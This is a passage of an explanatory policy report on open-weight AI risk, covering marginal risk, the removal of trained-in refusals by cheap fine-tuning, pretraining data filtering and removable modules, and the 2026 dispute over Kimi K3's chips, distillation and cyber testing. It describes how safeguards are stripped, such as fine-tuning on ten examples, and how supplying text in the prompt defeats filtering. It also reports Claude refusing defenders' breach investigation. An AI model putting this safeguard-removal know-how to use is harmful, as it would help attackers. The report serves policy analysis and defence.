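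The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Like o3, it could not complete any of five simulated break-ins without hints. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but could hardly make them on somebody else's network without being noticed.

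The real worst case could be worse than this, because the training sets were small and the team did not try putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as most urgent.

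### Measuring what a release adds

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. For hacking, it used only o3 as a comparison. At first it compared the biology version of gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's updated R1, and SecureBio's tests put the gpt-oss version about 3 to 5 points ahead. Before the work was finished, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI found that both were competitive with its biology version, so gpt-oss added less to what the public already had, although it was no less dangerous in itself.

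The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same harmful training or browsing tools. With them, the rival models would probably have scored higher, making the contribution of gpt-oss look even smaller.

OpenAI was estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had argued for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in February 2024. A model that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine. They also wanted assessments to consider how well existing defences would cope.

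NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, took up the idea in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended leaving open-weight models unrestricted for the time being, while the government collected and evaluated evidence and prepared to act if the risks grew.

Measuring marginal risk is sensible, because blocking a model that is no more dangerous than a dozen others would hurt its legitimate users and barely hinder criminals. But the result depends heavily on which models the developer compares its own with. GLM-5.3 was far better at building exploits than the open-weight GLM-5.2, but well behind the closed Claude Fable 5. It looks harmless compared with Fable 5, but the better comparison for misuse is with the models criminals could already run without supervision, and by that measure it was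 a big step.

### Ten small steps

Even with the right comparison, many small increases can add up. Suppose a test measures some dangerous skill, and a model that scores 60 per cent or more could seriously help a criminal. The best published model scores 40. Every developer follows the same rule, which is to publish a model only if it scores at most 3 points more than the best one already available. If each release uses the full allowance, the best score after $n$ releases is

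$$C_n = 40 + 3n.$$

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 4th | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 7th | 61 | 3 | 21 |
| 10th | 70 | 3 | 30 |

Every release passes, but the seventh crosses the danger line, and after the tenth the public has a model 30 points better than the one it started with. Developers might not notice the individual steps. Wallace and colleagues say the uncertainty in some of their results is several percentage points wide, so a gain of 3 points could easily look like no gain.

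A fixed limit of 60 would stop the seventh release. Its developer could object that people can already download a model that scores 58, so withholding one that scores 3 points higher would achieve very little. That is true of the seventh release on its own, but the next developer can say the same about the eighth. The limit therefore only works if developers agree on it in advance and keep to it even when a particular release looks harmless.

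The speed of the releases matters as well. If the ten releases took ten years, defenders might keep up with them, but they would have much more trouble if the releases came within one. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not finish a simulated break-in unaided. About a year later people could download GLM-5.3, which sometimes built complete exploits by itself. (The tests differ, so this gives only a rough idea of the pace.)

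Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, since the model also had to stay below the "High" level. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise tells developers to review whether a series of individually acceptable releases has become unacceptable as a whole, and to suspend any release that crosses fixed "red lines".

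However, the same framework calls for only simplified testing of models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier advances, an ability that required strict tests one year might get only simplified ones the next, even if no open-weight model had offered it before.

### Why trained-in safeguards come off

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without these safeguards have appeared since gpt-oss was released.

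A model learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens of text in pretraining. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It teaches the model to turn down certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. Undoing it takes little training, because the model only has to change how it responds and doesn't have to learn any biology or programming.

Attackers can also try as often as they like on their own computers. Only one person needs the skill to succeed, because they can upload the altered model for others to use.

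Fine-tuning can even remove safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a model's processing of dangerous subjects, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

Researchers have had limited success in making safeguards harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best resist only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

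Fine-tuning services expose closed models to the same attack, though the provider can close an attacker's account. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment that compromised a model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned a dangerous subject, an attacker has to teach it, which should be harder than removing a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

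A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final part of training, and kept many of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

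To measure the effect, the team used questions about harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. They had to choose the questions carefully, because a model could get 46 per cent right on the original test just by picking the longest of four answers. On a version that did not show the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

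The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models were still resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

This is impressive next to other safeguards, but the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that comes to

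$$2 \times 17 \times \$2 = \$68 \quad \text{to} \quad 2 \times 17 \times \$4 = \$136,$$

and an attacker could simply carry on for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be the real obstacle. The collection they used, together with related tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That might stop a lone criminal, but probably not a state.

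Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the text in the prompt. This is a serious weakness because many models can now search the web.

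Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little in such cases. A model with no knowledge of a subject might also search badly, as human beginners do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology collections by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Perhaps the remaining biology text was still enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien's team had tried to remove nearly all the relevant text. Casper and colleagues suspect that such details matter a lot, but developers rarely publish them.

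Filtering will probably help less against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also what a programmer needs to know to write secure software. And GLM-5.3's new hacking skill came from post-training, which filtering the pretraining text does not change.

### Removable modules

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A company could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would be expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one model with removable parts instead. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a software company, and two are at Anthropic.

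They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The main block of the layer, $E_1$, is always on. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is present and 0 if someone has removed it. When the training program reaches a text about virology, it switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. The knowledge of virology therefore collects mainly in that module, and removing the module takes most of it away.

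The team tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. By switching modules on and off, they got results close to those of five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute.

Modules worked better than filtering when only half the training texts had subject labels. On the subjects the team wanted to remove, the filtered models still had as much knowledge as 85 per cent of normal training would produce, compared with 60 per cent for the modular model.

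The 60 per cent figure overstates how much the model still knows about the subject that was meant to be removed, because some of it comes from general skill with language, which makes any text easier to predict. The team also found that removal became more thorough as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Even the largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. The team tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien's team used. They also don't know whether the separation would survive post-training, which every commercial model goes through. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) pursues a similar idea in models with a mixture-of-experts design, which gpt-oss also has. These models use only some of their parts for each token.

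If modules work in full-size models, a developer could publish a model without the dangerous ones and offer the complete version to approved customers. It would have to guard the withheld modules as closely as other companies guard whole models. This might be harder in one respect, because a module is much smaller than the full model, so a thief could copy it faster.

### Why one developer is enough

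Concordia AI and Z.ai are cautious about all these methods, even though Z.ai publishes open-weight models itself. In their framework, they rank filtering among the most durable defences, but say researchers still don't know which texts produce which abilities. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject. Even the tests developers use to check whether safeguards last can mislead them. The two organisations therefore recommend stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones.

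Suppose the methods did become reliable. They would still protect the public only if every developer capable of building a dangerous open-weight model used them, because a criminal can choose the least protected one. If eight companies could publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of leaving it out, the chance that all eight would do so is only

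$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Developers were far below 90 per cent in 2025. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from that year. Developers of six reported choosing training data with safety in mind, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Some of the others may have run such tests without reporting them. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

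Companies have little commercial reason to do more. Strict filtering may remove abilities that customers want, and a security firm or biology laboratory can switch to a competitor that didn't filter. A law could require tests or safeguards, but Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain models that people copy across borders.

Partial adoption could still delay public access to a dangerous ability if the leading open-weight developers took part. If Chinese developers left the ability out of their models and American developers did not, the public might get it about 84 days later than it otherwise would, based on Raschka's figures for the two countries' best open-weight models.

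Filtering training data can't remove an ability from a model that people have already downloaded, so it is too late to keep GLM-5.3's hacking skill out of circulation. Developers can still use filtering to leave out abilities that no open-weight model has yet, but they would have to start before pretraining the first model that might acquire them.

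## The 2026 dispute over Kimi K3: chips, distillation and testing

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day, K3 had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for web-page coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Some US officials reportedly considered banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter against restrictions. Amodei did not sign it, but he also opposed a ban, asking instead for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

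### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his post on X, which said the company had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios also said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, and kept changing how it accessed them to avoid detection. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the main target was Fable 5.

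Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Other researchers pointed out that Kratsios had offered no evidence of distillation, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5 in building K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and then switched it off for 18 days because of the export order, so customers had access to it for about four weeks at most before K3 launched. Fable 5 almost certainly came too late to affect the pretraining of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in post-training. Moonshot could also have trained K3 on answers from older American models, which Kratsios's accusation seems to cover.

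UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) the day after his post. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in 41 attempts. The best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated break-in called "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

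The average of 17 steps hides one run out of ten in which K3 took over the whole network. If every run has a one-in-ten chance, someone who tries ten times will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts. Still, K3 was clearly more capable than the models people could already download and less capable than closed models.

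Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported the same day that the Trump administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distillation. Officials also discussed banning models by country of origin, or requiring labels that state the country. The measures that followed did not apply to K3's weights, because the framework for voluntary reviews that the administration previewed in August exempted open-weight models, and the rule of 19 November was about chips.

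### The industry's letter

Huang led the campaign for Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open-weight models let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own model or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

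They concede that a developer loses control of its weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also think that more outside researchers can find and fix a model's problems if its weights are public, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

The best evidence for the point about defenders is the breach at Hugging Face, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also cites. Investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after Claude models refused much of the work. This shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them, but not that giving everyone such a model helps defenders more than attackers, since attackers want one too.

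Brookings also argues against a ban because it could have economic effects like those of high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. And a ban on use in the United States would leave the weights on servers all over the world.

Google and OpenAI signed a little later than the others. Both keep their strongest models closed, and the letter does not oblige anyone to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing.

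### Amodei's reply

Amodei responded on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, and the worst model might be one that it trains in secret and gives only to its army. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights can be riskier in this case, because their use is hard to monitor and they can't be withdrawn. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse a Chinese model in this way, so forbidding them to use it would do nothing to prevent these attacks.

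Critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Anthropic was by then preparing to go public, so it had a lot to lose from cheap rivals.

His opposition to a ban counts somewhat in his favour, since a ban would have helped Anthropic most directly. But the measures he supports would also help the company. Chip controls and action against distillation make it harder for Chinese competitors to catch up. Even a test that applies equally to everyone could be harder on open-weight developers, because a company that fails it with a closed model can add monitoring and filters and try again. Huang also has an interest, as Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open-weight models. The motives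 on both sides are suspect enough that it is better to judge each measure by what it would do.

The lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, those points have to come before publication. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tool for controlling weights that a Chinese company has put online. It does have some influence over the chips the company trains on and its access to American models.

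### Chips

A company needs thousands of advanced chips to pretrain a frontier model and many more for the experiments that come first. With fewer, it must train a smaller model or take longer. Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States. He expects them to help against misuse only indirectly, by slowing the training of models outside American jurisdiction.

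Chinese developers feel the shortage. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Liang also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

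Yet K3 was only 95 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index when its weights came out. Distillation, better methods and gaps in the export controls may each explain part of this. The Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Despite what Kratsios said, the rules therefore stopped Moonshot from buying a GB300 but arguably not from renting time on one in Thailand.

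The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres.

What would that do to the lag? Suppose each new open-weight model matches what closed models could do $b$ months before its release, and the releases come $T$ months apart. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model at some random moment then takes between $b$ and $b + T$ months to reach the public, or on average

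$$b + \frac{T}{2}.$$

With $b = 3$ months, roughly K3's figure, doubling $T$ from 6 months to 12 raises the average wait from 6 months to 9. $b$ would also grow if Moonshot's models were further behind on the day of release. Three extra months is comparable to what the public gains when a company prevents an early theft of its weights, but a chip rule would delay every ability in the next model, not just those in one stolen file.

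This estimate is optimistic because it assumes nobody else publishes in the meantime. The rule affects other Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but some depend less on those chips, and an American or European company could publish its own model. Companies can also improve a model between major releases. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after K3, and Z.ai added all of GLM-5.3's new hacking skill in post-training, which usually takes far less computing than training a new base model.

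Chip controls slow the development of Chinese models, but they might also give China another reason to publish them. Cheung and Wang think Beijing supports open weights partly because it is short of computing power. When the weights are public, developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to those models.

Export controls on chips do little to stop a criminal gang that needs only a few chips to run a trained model, though they do limit large-scale use by a government. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but cannot decide who leads in AI, because open-weight releases spread new work around the world. Buying time is still useful for preventing misuse.

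### Distillation

Measures against distillation are meant to deny a shortcut to developers who are behind. A developer that cannot collect millions of answers from Claude has to write its own training examples or spend more on reinforcement learning. Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

Anthropic can ban accounts, but only a government can impose sanctions. Sanctions could work on a company such as Moonshot because it has foreign customers to lose: it sells access to K3 abroad and collects licence fees from foreign hosts. Netscape also had customers to lose when the United States restricted the export of encryption. Sanctions would do little to deter a small group that distils a model and posts the result anonymously, though such a group is also less likely to have the chips for a frontier model.

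Illicit distillation is hard to prove because it looks like ordinary use from the outside, and the companies that complain about it hold most of the evidence. Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft. The letter's signatories similarly distinguish a widely used technique from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They want targeted legal and commercial remedies for the latter, and Amodei agrees. But a rule needs a clearer test than this, especially since Anthropic's critics regard distillation as a standard part of AI development. They also say the company is poorly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

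Distillation probably matters less for the most dangerous skills than for general ability. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, a competitor who distils it gets few examples of exploits to train on. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the tests Moonshot chose, yet never ran its own code in ExploitBench. This is only weak evidence, because Moonshot may not have trained K3 for hacking. A company can still build hacking skill by letting its own model practise, as Z.ai did, and a stronger general model is a better starting point for that.

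Even complete success would therefore not prevent reproduction. It would only delay followers until more efficient methods or more chips made up for the lost shortcut.

### Testing before release

Amodei's third measure would have independent testers check all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and wherever they come from, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He wants whether a particular model is too risky to be judged by its test results rather than by a general view of open weights.

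A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. AISI and CAISI published their findings on K3 four days before the weights came out, early enough to stop the release. They had found that K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network and that its safeguards did not interfere. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and no law required it to wait. Whether it should have waited is debatable, because K3 was far behind the closed models. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what result would count as too dangerous.

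The tests were also narrow because the way Moonshot hosted K3 let AISI and CAISI run only some of their hacking evaluations. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. A compulsory testing system could demand better access, but testers would still have to estimate what abilities people might add to a model later, as OpenAI tried to do by training gpt-oss for harmful tasks. K3 did not complete any exploits in July, but by November anyone could download a successor that performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated break-ins.

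The Wire China warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements will be mistaken. An open-weight model that passes a badly designed test spreads widely, so tests for open-weight models need a larger margin of safety than tests for closed ones.

A compulsory test would also raise constitutional questions in the United States if failing it barred a company from publishing its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Bernstein case on encryption never produced a binding ruling on whether code counts as speech.

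American law alone would not be enough, because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Amodei acknowledges that testing has to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest. Some Chinese scholars support this. Cheung and Wang cite Huang Li, who wants the government to ban publishing any weights that could be used to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. Read strictly, the part about computer flaws would have prevented the release of both K3 and GLM-5.3.

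### Preparing during the lag

Stronger defences reduce the harm that a model can do after anyone publishes it. No other measure here helps against models already online. Toner's "adaptation buffer" gives defenders time to build these defences. Defenders can see from a closed model which capabilities are coming and prepare for that specific threat.

Testing helps even if it never blocks a release, because someone has to notice when a closed model gains a new ability and tell the people who need to know. Guarding the weights keeps the defenders' buffer from ending early, and chip controls and action against distillation can lengthen it. But these measures achieve little if defenders don't use the time, and Project Glasswing showed that repairs can be slow even after good warnings.

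Amodei doubts that the time will be enough for biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. In software, by contrast, a defender can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. He therefore rejects the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

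If a defence takes $D$ months to build and open models lag closed ones by $L$ months, defenders must start at least $D - L$ months before the first closed model has the dangerous ability. If $D$ is 24 months and the lag is the 4 to 6.5 months that researchers have measured for general ability and hacking, defenders would have to start 17.5 to 20 months ahead. Nobody knows whether the lag in biology is similar, but it would have to be several times longer before it made sense to wait for a closed model to show the ability.

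This is a serious objection to relying on the buffer alone, but preparation is still worthwhile. Some defences, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks, don't depend on knowing the virus, and governments can set up vaccine factories in advance. They can then use the buffer to finish the work and adapt it to the particular threat. For dangers where even this would take too long, it becomes much more important to keep the ability out of open-weight models altogether and to prevent the theft of any closed model that has it.

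### Will open releases continue?

All these calculations depend on Chinese companies, which publish the strongest open-weight models. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called on the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source". In the same speech, he asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

The Chinese government has good reasons to keep supporting publication. Open weights help make up for the country's lack of chips, spread its technical standards to developing countries, and let banks and the army run models offline without a foreign supplier. Companies benefit too. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, says publishing made the company famous and brought in paying customers. He adds that American customers would not otherwise trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

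An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for Chinese security, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States already has better ones. That argument weakens as smaller models improve, and it leaves out attackers who need only a few machines.

Support for publication is not unanimous. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service while publishing most of its other models. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release. At a court roundtable in May, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Companies would register ordinary models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls,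 and in principle not publish technology that bears on national security.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models on foreign servers but not foreigners' use of a model over the internet. America's abandoned export-control category 4E091 also covered weights but not hosted access, though it exempted published weights. Under the Chinese draft, companies would need a licence even for open releases, but *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that they would get it automatically. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release by 22 October.

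An automatic licence doesn't stop anyone from publishing, but it gives officials a list of who is publishing what and a procedure they can tighten later. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply but is not doing so now. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, sees a potential shift in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month. The draft may matter less than it seems, because the Chinese government can already use legal or other means to stop companies from releasing weights without a new rule, as Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press.

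The most likely change is therefore a limit on the most capable models, with weaker ones still free to download. That would lengthen the lag for the abilities that worry governments most. But a limit imposed in 2027 could not undo the release of K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. American companies might also fill some of the gap, as the letter's signatories hope.

If developers did stop releasing frontier open-weight models, theft would become a much more important way for new abilities to reach the public. Anthropic and OpenAI would have more reason to pay for strong security, because a stolen model would stay ahead of freely available models for longer. So would DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have so far had little need to protect weights they were about to publish. Officials at the Commerce Ministry's meetings had already raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence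 under China's National Security Law.
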